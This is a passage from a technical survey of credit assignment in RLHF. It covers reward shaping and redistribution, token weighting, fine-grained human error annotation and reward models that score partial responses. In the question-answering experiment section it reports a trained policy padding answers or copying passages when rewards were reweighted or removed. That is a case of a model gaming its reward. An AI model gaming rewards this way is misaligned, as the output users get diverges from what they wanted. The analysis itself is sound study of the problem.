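*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a two-step problem that can be used to show how training on outdated credits can teach the wrong choice. The first choice leads to situation B or situation C. In B, a good second choice earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. In C, a good second choice earns 2/3 and a bad one earns 1/2. Suppose the credits come from a policy that goes to B and always makes the bad second choice. Going to C then gets a credit of 1/2 and going to B gets 0, although the best outcome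 is in B. If training weights each choice only by its own credit and never recomputes the credits, the policy learns to go to C. If the credits are recomputed after the policy has learned to make good second choices, going to B gets 1/3 more credit than going to C.

### Moving reward without changing the best policy

The punchline's reward could reach the set-up in another way, by moving to an earlier point in the text. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to do this safely. Their method, potential-based shaping, is the general form of the adjustment that leaves DPO's comparisons unchanged. The number $\Phi$ given to each prefix is called its potential, and without discounting each chunk's new reward is

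$$r'_i = r_i + \Phi(\text{text after chunk } i) - \Phi(\text{text before chunk } i)$$

As long as $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, every continuation of a prefix gains or loses the same amount of reward, so the best policy stays the same. If finished responses have different potentials, the policy is also rewarded for ending with a high one, which can change the best policy.

In the joke example, we could set the potential to 1 after opening Y and to 0 everywhere else. Y then gets 1, its punchline gets 0, and X still gets 0.2, so even own-reward training favors Y. If the potential after Y is only 0.1, Y gets 0.1 and its punchline gets 0.9. The total for Y is still 1, so the best policy hasn't changed, but own-reward training favors X again. The guarantee therefore holds for any potential, but only if each chunk's update includes the rewards that come after it.

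RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, is designed to find the redistribution that removes this condition. Its original version trained a separate recurrent network to spread a delayed reward over earlier steps. As Ielanskyi and colleagues restate the theory, a redistribution is optimal if the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. This can also be stated in terms of the Q-value, the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given situation. The expected reward for each step is then the change in Q-value from the step before. The first step has no earlier Q-value to subtract, so Y gets 1 and X gets 0.2. The punchline gets 0. Subtracting the baseline of 0.6 from the rewards for Y and X gives the +0.4 and −0.4 from before.

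Redistribution keeps each response's total reward the same, so every policy has the same expected reward as before and the best policy doesn't change. If the redistribution is also optimal, all the terms with $j$ after $i$ vanish, so training each part on its own reward follows the true gradient. But the Q-values depend on the current policy, so a redistribution that is optimal for one policy generally isn't optimal after an update.

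Jia and colleagues prove that credits from an old policy can still be safe. If $\mu$ is any fixed policy and each step's reward is its advantage under $\mu$, the expected sum of those rewards for another policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The second term is a constant, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the original reward. This is potential-based shaping with $\mu$'s value function as the potential. In their two-step problem, the advantages are 0 and 1 along the best path through B, and 1/2 and 1/6 along the best path through C. The sums are 1 and 2/3, which are the true rewards. The same credits misled the policy when each choice was trained only on its own credit.

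Using Q-values themselves as step rewards doesn't work. Under the old policy, they add up to 0 + 1 = 1 through B and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 through C, so C has the higher total. The Q-value of the first step already includes the reward expected at the second, and the sum counts it again. A process reward model that predicts the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer estimates a Q-value, so adding its scores over the steps of a response risks the same double counting.

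Discounting can also change the best policy. In *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) study agents whose actions are short texts, such as "Walk to kitchen". The environment rewards the complete action, while training treats each token as a step. With a discount factor below 1 between tokens, longer actions lose more of their value. For example, with a factor of 0.99, a 50-token action worth 1 has a discounted value of 0.61 at its first token, while a 5-token action worth 0.7 has a discounted value of 0.67, so the policy would learn to choose the worse action.

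Wen and colleagues solve this by discounting between actions but not between the tokens of one action. They prove that the resulting algorithm, POAD, has the same optimum as training on whole actions. It can also separate the tokens that matter from those that don't. Suppose an agent needs coffee and is equally likely to walk to the kitchen, the TV or the coffee table, and only the kitchen earns a reward of 1. All three actions start with "Walk to", so the expected reward stays at 0.33 through those words and they get no credit. "Kitchen" then gets +0.67. In expectation, this is a targeted decomposition, and each token's credit depends on what else the policy could have written at that point.

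### Scores that ignore the context

Shaping and redistribution assume that the chunk rewards add up to the correct total. If a scorer gives a chunk the same reward in every context, but the chunk's real value varies, the totals are wrong. For example, suppose the hedge "I may be mistaken about this" is worth +1 when the facts are uncertain and −0.4 when they are certain, and a response without it earns 0. A scorer given only the hedge can at best assign it its average value across contexts.

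| Share of uncertain contexts | Average worth of a hedge | What the policy learns | Average reward earned | Average reward available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.3 | Always hedge | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20% | −0.12 | Never hedge | 0 | 0.2 |

The best policy in both rows hedges only when it is uncertain, but training on a fixed score can't produce that policy. The trained policy hedges everywhere if more than about 29% of contexts are uncertain and nowhere if fewer are, and better optimisation only makes it follow the wrong rule more consistently.

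The average also depends on whose hedges the scorer learned from. Suppose 20% of contexts are uncertain, but careful writers place 80% of their hedges in those contexts. The hedges in the training data are then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = +0.72 on average. A policy trained on this score hedges everywhere and earns −0.12 on average, which is worse than never hedging. The score was accurate for the writers' hedges but became inaccurate when the policy began to hedge in other places.

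Training on the response-level reward doesn't have this problem. On average it makes hedges more likely in uncertain contexts and less likely in certain ones, so a policy that can tell the contexts apart can eventually learn both rules. The signal is noisier, but the noise averages out with more samples, unlike the error of a context-free score.

### Token weights that average one

Another way to combine chunk credits with a response-level reward is to keep the advantage $A$ of the whole response and change only how strongly it applies to each token. In S2T-RLHF, which divides a reward among sentences and then among tokens, Chen and colleagues turn the shares into weights $w_t$ and use

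$$A_t = A \cdot \frac{w_t}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight in the response. The multipliers $w_t/\bar w$ average one, so the average of the token advantages is still $A$. Chen and colleagues conclude that this makes the method consistent with the original PPO formulation. It does keep the total credit, but in general it changes the expected gradient.

A baseline cancels out only if every possible next token has the same weight. Suppose the policy uses two openings, U and V, equally often. 60% of responses that open with U get a reward of 1, as do 40% of those that open with V, and the rest get 0. The baseline is 0.2, the average reward over a batch of mostly harder prompts. Without weights, the average multiplier is +0.4 on U and +0.2 on V. Raising the probability of one opening lowers that of the other, so U, with the larger multiplier, becomes more likely, as it should.

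Now suppose every response consists of an opening and a second chunk of equal length. U has a weight of 0.5 and the chunk after it 1.5, while V has a weight of 1.5 and the chunk after it 0.5, so the weights average one in each response. The average multiplier becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2 on U and 1.5 × 0.2 = +0.3 on V, so the update makes the worse opening more likely. With a baseline of 0.5, the correct average for this prompt, the weighted multipliers would be +0.05 and −0.15, and U would become more likely. An error in the baseline normally just adds noise, but with these weights it can reverse the update. Chen and colleagues allow either a value function or a batch-wide average as the baseline, and both can be far off for a particular prompt.

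Weights that depend only on the text before a token are safer. They multiply all the alternatives at that point by the same positive number, so the baseline still cancels and the better choice still gains probability. The overall gradient can still change direction, because all positions share the same model parameters and some now count for more. The weights in S2T-RLHF depend on more than the preceding text. Its token weights come from a network that reads each token's representation, its sentence weights come from altering the finished response, and dividing by $\bar w$ brings in later tokens.

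Chen and colleagues also clip the weighted multipliers and mix them with ordinary uniform ones. In the example, an equal mixture gives U a weight of 0.75 and V a weight of 1.25. The average multipliers become +0.30 and +0.25, so U gains again, but its lead is 0.05 instead of the 0.2 it has with uniform weights. They mainly aim for stable training, and a slightly biased update can be worth using if it is much less noisy. Experiments have to show whether it is, since weights that average one don't guarantee it.

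### Recovering chunk rewards from totals

Even when only whole responses are scored, it may be possible to infer what each part is worth. Suppose sentences A and B together score 1.0, A and C score 0.7, and B and C score 0.5. If the reward is additive and an empty response scores 0, A must be worth 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0.1. A response with all three should then score 1.1, and a different score would show that the reward isn't additive. If A and B always appeared together, we could infer only their combined worth.

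Efroni and colleagues turn this reasoning into a learning algorithm. They assume a finite set of situations and actions, where each situation-action pair has a fixed average reward. The learner sees which pairs occurred and the noisy total reward, and uses least-squares regression to estimate the reward for each pair. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. Over $K$ episodes, the regret of their algorithms grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

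The constants in these bounds grow with the number of situations and actions. If every prefix is a separate situation, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ situations after ten tokens, and the bounds are too large to be useful. Efroni and colleagues also warn that the plain policy gradient, which needs no estimate of the separate rewards, can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length when good behaviour is hard to discover.

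Jia and colleagues replace the count of situations with a measure of how well the data cover the behaviour of interest. They fit step rewards to the totals in a fixed dataset and then hand the fitted rewards to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

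$H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of recorded episodes, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $C$ is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a situation to how often the data contain that pair. Learning from step rewards depends on coverage in the same way, so learning from totals is worse only by extra factors of $H$. The result assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, that each step reward depends only on the current situation and action, and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

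Surprisingly, this works even though errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. A fitted function might overrate the first half of an episode and underrate the second half by the same amount. But many different beginnings can lead to the same situation and be followed by the same continuations. If the error varied from one beginning to another, the errors in the continuations could not cancel it in every case, so some fitted totals would not match the actual totals.

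The argument loses its force when the situation is the whole text so far, because two different beginnings then never lead to the same situation. The sum assumption becomes trivial, since the last token can receive the entire response-level reward, but the difficulty moves to $C$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that covering single steps then amounts to covering complete responses. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the data source to choose each of 100 tokens, it is about 13,800 times as likely to write the whole response. Where the situation doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio for each step stays at 1.1.

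To benefit from the theorem, one would need a summary of the earlier text that is the same for many responses but still determines what the next chunk is worth. A spelling grader needs no summary, but a grader of jokes needs one that records the set-up.

When the learner has to collect its own data, an additive reward is not always enough to make totals a good substitute for step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find that totals are almost as good as step rewards if a single data distribution could cover every policy under consideration. But they also construct a two-step problem whose additive reward has $d$ unknown parameters, where about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with step rewards are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while the number needed with totals grows exponentially in $d$. They also show that if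 the learner fits a reward model first and then explores with it, it can keep collecting uninformative data. Their main algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward and the value function together.

The form of the feedback also affects how much splitting helps. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal chunks and assume an additive reward. If the learner receives the sum of rewards in each chunk, using more chunks hardly improves the best achievable regret. If it receives only a thumbs up or down for each chunk, with the probability of a thumbs up given by the logistic function of the chunk's reward, the regret bound contains the factor $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. With $H r_{\max} = 10$, this factor is about 148 for one chunk and 2.7 for five.

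The difference arises because the logistic function is nearly flat for large rewards. Episodes with total rewards of 6 and 8 get a thumbs up 99.8% and 99.97% of the time, so a learner can hardly tell them apart. Chunks with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 get a thumbs up 65% and 69% of the time. The equal chunks don't suit text well, but *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the setting to chunks whose number and lengths the algorithm chooses after seeing the episode, although the underlying reward is still a sum over steps.

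Some theoretical work does not assume that the reward is a sum over steps. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) give the learner one good-or-bad label per episode and assume that a model with unknown parameters generates the labels. Their algorithm's average loss per episode still shrinks towards zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) allows several grades instead of two and defines the reward as a function of known features of the whole episode. A feature could record that a set-up and its punchline both appear, so these models can represent interactions between parts of a response. But someone has to supply the features in advance, and the learned reward belongs to the whole response, so it does not by itself assign credit to individual chunks.

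## Whether people can locate what they like or dislike in a response

If people could score the chunks of a response themselves, there would be no need to infer those scores from whole-response scores. In a 2020 commentary on the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, a blogger suggested that annotators could mark individual tokens as good or bad. Training would then raise the probability of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad, without reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada" in a piece of nonfiction. The reader wants "Canada" to be less likely at that point, which is already a preference about next-token probabilities. Under RLHF, the reader instead judges the whole text, and identifying "Canada" as the problem requires many such judgments.

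A commenter objected that this was the same method with a horizon of one token. The horizon is the number of steps over which training has to assign credit, so it is the length of the summary in the original method and one in the proposal. The blogger replied that shortening the horizon only makes sense if the rewards change too. With a single reward at the end and a horizon of one, the policy would match the starting model until the very last token, which would get all the credit. With a reward on each marked token, a one-step horizon is sensible, and the commenter agreed. (It still ignores a token's effect on later text, which is how own-reward training came to prefer the opening that spoiled the joke.)

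The proposal assumes that the text before a token is enough to judge it. This holds for many factual errors, but not for a false sentence that the next sentence corrects. It also assumes that the error belongs to a particular token. In "Paris, the capital of Canada", the wrong token is "Paris" if the prompt was "What is the capital of Canada?" and "Canada" if the prompt was about France. If the prompt was to write about any capital city, changing either word would fix the phrase, so two annotators could see the same error and mark different words.

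### Marking errors in long answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected marks on text but still used reinforcement learning. Their policy answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages. Fifteen crowd workers checked one answer to each of about 3,350 questions. They marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans whose facts were wrong or unsupported by the passages. They did not check the facts in text already marked as irrelevant. If an answer left out information, they marked the passage sentences that contained it. They also rewrote each answer to fix the errors.

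Two workers marked the same 300 answers, and their span boundaries seldom matched exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore used coarser units. They split sentences at commas and semicolons, and the workers agreed on whether there was a relevance error for 83% of the pieces. The workers agreed about factual errors for 92% of sentences and about missing information for 85% of answers. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Workers found 75% of all answers incomplete, so two people randomly calling answers incomplete at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Marking the errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking pairs drawn from four answers.

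The marks supplied the training data for three reward models. The first gives each piece of a sentence +1 if the model predicts no relevance error and −1 otherwise. The second does the same for factual errors in each sentence, and the third gives the whole answer one score for completeness. All three take the whole answer as input, so the reward for a piece or sentence can change with the text around it. PPO then trained the policy on a sum of their rewards, weighted 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

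Annotators compared the resulting policy with one trained on whole-answer preferences from the same workers. On 200 test questions, the policy trained on marks made fewer relevance and factual errors, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Overall preferences were closer. Annotators preferred the answer from the policy trained on marks on 61 questions (30.5%), preferred the other policy's answer on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The two policies' reward models had also learned different kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing where the errors were.

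A second experiment better isolates the effect of where the reward is placed, although it used no human marks. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity detector as the reward. One policy received a single score at the end. The other received the change in score after each sentence; these are prefix differences, so the totals are the same up to a constant. The most toxic of four samples per prompt scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, compared with 0.192 before training. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text by an automatic measure. However, Wu and colleagues tuned the two methods separately and used different KL penalties, which may explain part of the gain.

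The three rewards in the question-answering experiment pulled against each other. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and got noticeably different policies:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Pieces with no predicted relevance error | Sentences with no predicted factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
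| 0.2 | 110 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

A likely reason is that padding earns a positive reward at the lowest relevance weight. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence made of two pieces. Leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty, it gains 0.5 for the facts and loses the relevance weight twice, so the net reward is −0.3 with a weight of 0.4, −0.1 with 0.3 and +0.1 with 0.2. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and the average length rose from 102 to 179. Without the factuality model, it gave short, direct answers that were often made up. Annotators had marked where the errors were, but the policy also depended on how much weight the researchers gave each kind of error.

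### Scores defined as sums of marked errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by adding up penalties for marked errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply it to leading translation systems, with access to the full documents. Their ranking differed substantially from one by crowd workers and clearly favoured human translations over machine output.

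An annotator marks each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy or grammar, and rates its severity. An error is major if it significantly changes the meaning, and minor if it is noticeable but leaves the meaning largely intact. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) gives a major error a weight of 5, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, as Freitag and colleagues do.

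Suppose a source text tells patients to take a tablet before meals. The translation says "after meals", contains one clumsy phrase and lacks a comma. One annotator marks all three errors, giving a penalty of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second marks only the wrong instruction, giving a penalty of 5, so the average is 5.55. Each annotator's score has a targeted decomposition, with the marked errors as the named chunks. This follows from how the score is defined, so it isn't evidence that readers' dislike of a translation adds up in the same way.

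Adding up the penalties for marked errors sometimes misjudges a translation's quality. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that uses the verb for entering data. The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked a single mistake in two places, and a sum of penalties would count it twice. They also point out that repeating a text with two major errors in full, along with its translation, raises the penalty from 10 to 20 although the quality of the translation is unchanged.

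### Agreement on where the errors are

Agreement between annotators depends on how closely their marks have to match. *LQM* (2026), which adapts MQM, measures agreement on 377 translations that two people annotated, using the F1 score, which is 1 if all of their marks match and 0 if none do. F1 is 0.82 if any overlap counts as a match, 0.44 if the boundaries have to be identical, and 0.39 if the error type and severity also have to match.

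These annotators mostly found the same faulty regions, but other studies show less agreement. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark the same translations again two months later, and only 29% of the errors overlapped with an error that the same person had marked before. Groups also differ greatly in how many errors they mark: one group using MQM marked 0.53 per segment of text, while another had marked 3.37 on the same material. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) calculates agreement for the data that Freitag and colleagues annotated, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For English-to-German translations in two successive years, agreement on spans was 0.46 and 0.50.

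Text can be unmarked because the annotator missed an error. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at errors that appeared in two translations of the same text. Professional translators marked these shared errors consistently only 27% of the time when they saw the Chinese–English translations separately, but 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. A method that gives unmarked text a credit of zero treats missed errors as harmless.

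Marks from several people can separate words that nearly everyone objects to from words that bother one person. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) counts how many of up to six annotators marked each word. Automatic error detectors matched these counts better as the number of annotators grew. With only one annotator's marks, the ranking of the detectors could depend on which annotator the researchers used.

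Language models can provide marks more cheaply than people, but using them doesn't resolve the disagreements. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found only moderate agreement between language models and skilled human annotators, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers.

### Locating an error and pricing it

Annotators can agree completely on where an error occurs in a response and still disagree on how much it lowers the response-level reward. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) allows for this in its measure of agreement, which gives half a point when two people mark the same character but assign different severities.

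MQM's error weights are conventions, and they can determine which translation scores better. Suppose translation A has one major error and translation B has six minor ones. With the usual weights, A's penalty is 5 and B's is 6, so A scores better. If a major error has a weight of 10 instead, B scores better, although the marked errors are the same. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compares several sets of weights and keeps 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors because they gave the most stable rankings across random samples, though the correlation between rankings was still only 0.27. Stability also doesn't measure how much readers mind an error, so the most stable weights aren't necessarily the right ones.

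One way to check the penalties given to errors is to see whether they predict which text people prefer. Song and colleagues had the same three professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two translations side by side, and choose the better of two without marking anything. Counting ties as a third outcome, penalties from separate marking matched the direct choices for 55% of pairs, and penalties from side-by-side marking matched them for 63%. Given how often each method produced ties, random verdicts would match about 40% of the time.

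Much of the mismatch between marks and direct choices may be noise, because the two ways of marking agreed with each other for only 64% of pairs. Side-by-side marks predicted the direct choices about as well as they predicted the other set of marks. The test was also hard, because Song and colleagues chose pairs of systems with similar quality. When they averaged over many texts, the three methods agreed on the better system in nine of the ten pairs.

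Kocmi and colleagues found more direct evidence that people's overall judgments include something missing from their marks. Their annotators first marked errors and then gave the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared both this score and an MQM-style sum of the same person's marks with independent MQM scores. The overall score correlated better in both runs (0.227 against 0.170, and 0.250 against 0.236), even though the independent scores were themselves sums of marked errors, which should have favoured the sum.

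They also replaced parts of some translations with random words. The damaged version got a lower overall score in 86% of cases, but annotators marked the damaged words in only 56%. With MQM, which calculates scores entirely from the marks, annotators marked them in 76%. People who can also give an overall score may mark errors less carefully, so collecting both doesn't guarantee that they'll match.

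### Marks and edits on open-ended responses

Translation is a favourable case because annotators can check each phrase against a source text, and researchers have since trained translation models on such marks. An open-ended response often has no source that determines what it should say. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) examines long responses to demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Annotators saw two responses at a time, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons for each mark and chose the better response. On average they marked 4.7 disliked spans per response and only 0.5 liked ones. The whole task took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for choosing alone.

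Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators didn't necessarily disagree, because nobody had asked them to mark everything and they might have endorsed each other's marks if asked. This is a reasonable argument for using the marks as advice, but it is less helpful for splitting a reward, because an unmarked sentence could be good, neutral or bad.

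The researchers used the marks to produce edits instead of numerical rewards. The language model that had written a response rewrote it one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and they trained the model to prefer each version to the previous one. Annotators therefore didn't have to find exact boundaries. An annotator could mark one imprecise word, and the model could rewrite the whole clause if needed.

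The edits worked well as training data. In human comparisons, the model trained on successive versions had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preference pairs, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. However, training only on the original and the fully edited response gave 1612, which was not significantly lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a better version of the same response, with little evidence that separating the edits added much. The choice of training loss also mattered, because ordinary DPO could fail catastrophically on the successive versions, which differ very little from each other.

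An edit can also be used to measure how much an error affects the score. Scoring the response before and after a single edit is a form of leaving one chunk out, with a corrected version put in its place. CH-Wang and colleagues did not collect such scores, and they say they cannot estimate how much each revision improves the reward. They doubt that every step is an improvement, because a half-edited response may be inconsistent in style or aims. The value of one edit can therefore depend on whether another follows. For example, changing only the first half of a formal letter to a casual tone might make the letter worse, while changing both halves might make it better than the original.

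Experts could edit responses directly, which would avoid relying on a model's rewrites. But CH-Wang and colleagues note that this takes more concentration than highlighting and is hard to do at scale.

### Faults that have no place in the text

Omissions are the clearest difficulty for marks, and annotation schemes handle them differently. Kocmi and colleagues provide a "missing" tag outside the translation. Wu and colleagues had workers mark the source passages, which works only when the source contains everything the answer should have included. *Text2Grad* (2025), a method that trains on written criticism, has GPT-4o mark the good and poor phrases in summaries. Under its instructions, a phrase is poor if more important content could replace it. This gives the omission a location, but the phrase marked as poor may be accurate and well written.

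An error of order can be marked in more than one place. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) shows two annotators marking different spans for the same word-order error in a Croatian translation. The problem is larger in instructions that tell the reader to switch off the power only after describing how to touch the wires. Every sentence may be correct, and moving the warning to the beginning would fix the fault. Negative credit on the warning would instead train the policy to leave it out, which would make the response worse.

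Length poses a similar problem. If a user asks for three suggestions and gets ten equally good ones, an annotator could strike out any seven. The marks would correctly show that there are seven too many, but the choice of which seven would be arbitrary, and training would penalize those suggestions even though they are no worse than the three left.

Tone and coherence often depend on the whole response. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators give reasons for highlighting a span, such as an unsuitable tone, one-sidedness or a lack of depth, but also asked them separately what they liked or disliked about each response as a whole. A condescending answer may contain one insulting phrase that an annotator can mark, or it may explain the obvious in every paragraph though no single sentence is offensive. In the second case the annotator could highlight the entire response, but that would give every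 token the same signal, as a response-level reward already does.

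## How reward models score parts of a response

People take time to mark each chunk of a response and often disagree, so methods such as RED, SCAR and S2T-RLHF get chunk scores from a reward model instead. A reward model can score any text, including half a response, but it was trained only on people's comparisons of complete responses, so it is unclear what its score for half a response means.

### Scores for unfinished responses

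We can score an unfinished response by taking the reward model's output at the latest token, which depends only on the text up to that point. We can also add the end-of-sequence token and score the fragment as if the policy had stopped there.

Suppose a response to the Apollo 11 question has given the right date but hasn't named the crew yet. If we score it as finished, it should get close to 0, because it answers only half of the question. But if the policy nearly always names the crew next, the finished response will probably score near 1. Prefix differences would give the date sentence almost no credit if we score the partial response as finished, but could give it most of the credit if we predict the final score instead.

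Reward models are usually trained with a loss that applies only to complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained this way may therefore give any value to an unfinished response. For example, it could output 0 at every token before the last and the correct reward at the last, and still have the lowest possible training loss.

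The theorem covers only what the loss permits. A real network's intermediate outputs could still be sensible, because it uses the same parameters at every position. Nikulkov (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. He trained reward models of seven sizes and types on one set of preference pairs and checked how often they scored the preferred response higher. They were right 84% to 94% of the time with complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time with the output at the middle token, where guessing would give 50%.

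The first halves did contain useful evidence. When Nikulkov changed the training so that intermediate outputs had to predict the final score, the largest model was right 88.9% of the time given the same half-responses. The near-chance results therefore come from the training method.

### Training on unfinished responses

Rashid and colleagues studied a way to use a reward model without training the policy. At each step, the method takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text so far with each candidate added, and adds a multiple of that score to the candidate's log-probability. If the reward model output 0 until the last token, the method could affect only the choice of that token.

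Their remedy is to train the reward model on unfinished responses as well. They cut both responses in a preference pair after the same number of tokens, $i$, and minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{+}^{1:i}) - r(x,y_{-}^{1:i})\big)$$

where $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of a response. Nobody has compared these beginnings. They inherit the label of the complete responses, so if the better response opens badly, its opening gets the wrong label. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people would find it hard to compare unfinished texts at all. They prove that with unlimited data the scores still have a definite meaning. The logistic function of the difference between two beginnings' scores is the probability that a response starting with the first will beat a response starting with the second.

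The remedy has two drawbacks. First, the resulting text no longer follows the policy that RLHF would produce. Under that policy, a token's probability depends on the rewards of all the complete responses that could follow it, and the number of these responses grows exponentially with length. Training on beginnings avoids computing all these rewards, but it makes the next-token probabilities proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for texts of $i$ tokens and one for texts of $i-1$ tokens. Second, the reward model has to run ten times for each token. This adds 4.3 times the language model's own computation when the language model is GPT-2 Large, and 0.47 times when it is the much larger Llama 2 7B with the same reward model.

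The benefit varied by task. On Reddit summaries, a separate reward model gave an average score of 2.36 to text guided by the new scores, 1.57 to text guided by a reward model trained only on complete responses, and 2.41 to text from a policy trained with PPO. Part of the gain came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the best one, since text guided by the new scores averaged only 2.06 without sampling. On a dialogue task, the two guided methods averaged −0.88 and −0.97, respectively, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance.

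Nikulkov's method uses the final score itself as the target. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the squared gap between each intermediate output and the final one:

$$\sum_{k} \big(r(x,y^{1:k}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The first penalty sums the squared differences between the final score and the output at each earlier token. Training treats the final score as fixed, so this penalty changes only the intermediate outputs. Its average is smallest when each output equals the expected final score given the text so far. A second penalty pulls each output towards the next one, which reduces jumps at unimportant tokens. PPO trains its value function with objectives of the same form, so the reward model also becomes a value function.

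One of Nikulkov's examples is a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. A response that gives 10 instead of 8 loses much of its score at that token, then recovers part of it over the following numbers, which are correct. Another response lists an eleventh number, and its score falls when the list continues past the tenth. Prefix differences therefore place the error in an overlong list at the point where it exceeds the requested length. If the items were interchangeable, a human annotator could have marked any of them as the extra one.

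The same experiments included a DPO-type reward model, whose implied token rewards need no extra penalty. It was right 74% to 80% of the time at the middle token, far more often than an ordinary reward model. But with complete responses it was right 78% to 84% of the time, less often than the ordinary reward model at every size.

Nikulkov points out that an expected final score is different from the quality of the text so far. His largest model identified the preferred response 88.9% of the time from half of each response and 93.6% of the time from all of it, so in this dataset the first half is usually enough to predict which response is preferred. An opening can get a high score because good responses tend to begin that way, even if the opening adds little. The expectation is also based on continuations in the training data, and the policy being trained may continue differently. The model's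 outputs only approximate this expectation, with larger errors early in the response.

Reward models trained to predict the outcome also don't reliably locate mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in the steps of mathematical solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version of Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 out of 100 after training only on whether final answers were correct. A model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3, although it was also nine times as large.

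### Sampling many endings

We can measure the expected final reward directly, without asking a network to predict it. The procedure is to stop the response at some point, have the policy finish it many times, and average the rewards of the results. Doing this just before and just after a chunk gives the chunk's value:

$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{ending } k \text{ after chunk } i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{ending } k \text{ before chunk } i)$$

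This is called Monte Carlo estimation because it relies on random samples. Each $R$ is the reward of a complete response, so the method never involves scoring an unfinished one. The estimates are right on average for any number of endings $K$, and the values across a whole response add up to the final reward minus the expected reward for the prompt. Each value includes the chunk's effect on what the current policy writes next.

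In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO's value function with this procedure. They trained policies on mathematical problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used nine endings at each step of a solution and gave every token in a step the same advantage. Nine endings give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.17 at each point if the chance of success is 50%, and 0.24 for the difference between two points. Training averages these errors over many responses. Accuracy rose as the number of endings increased from one to three to nine.

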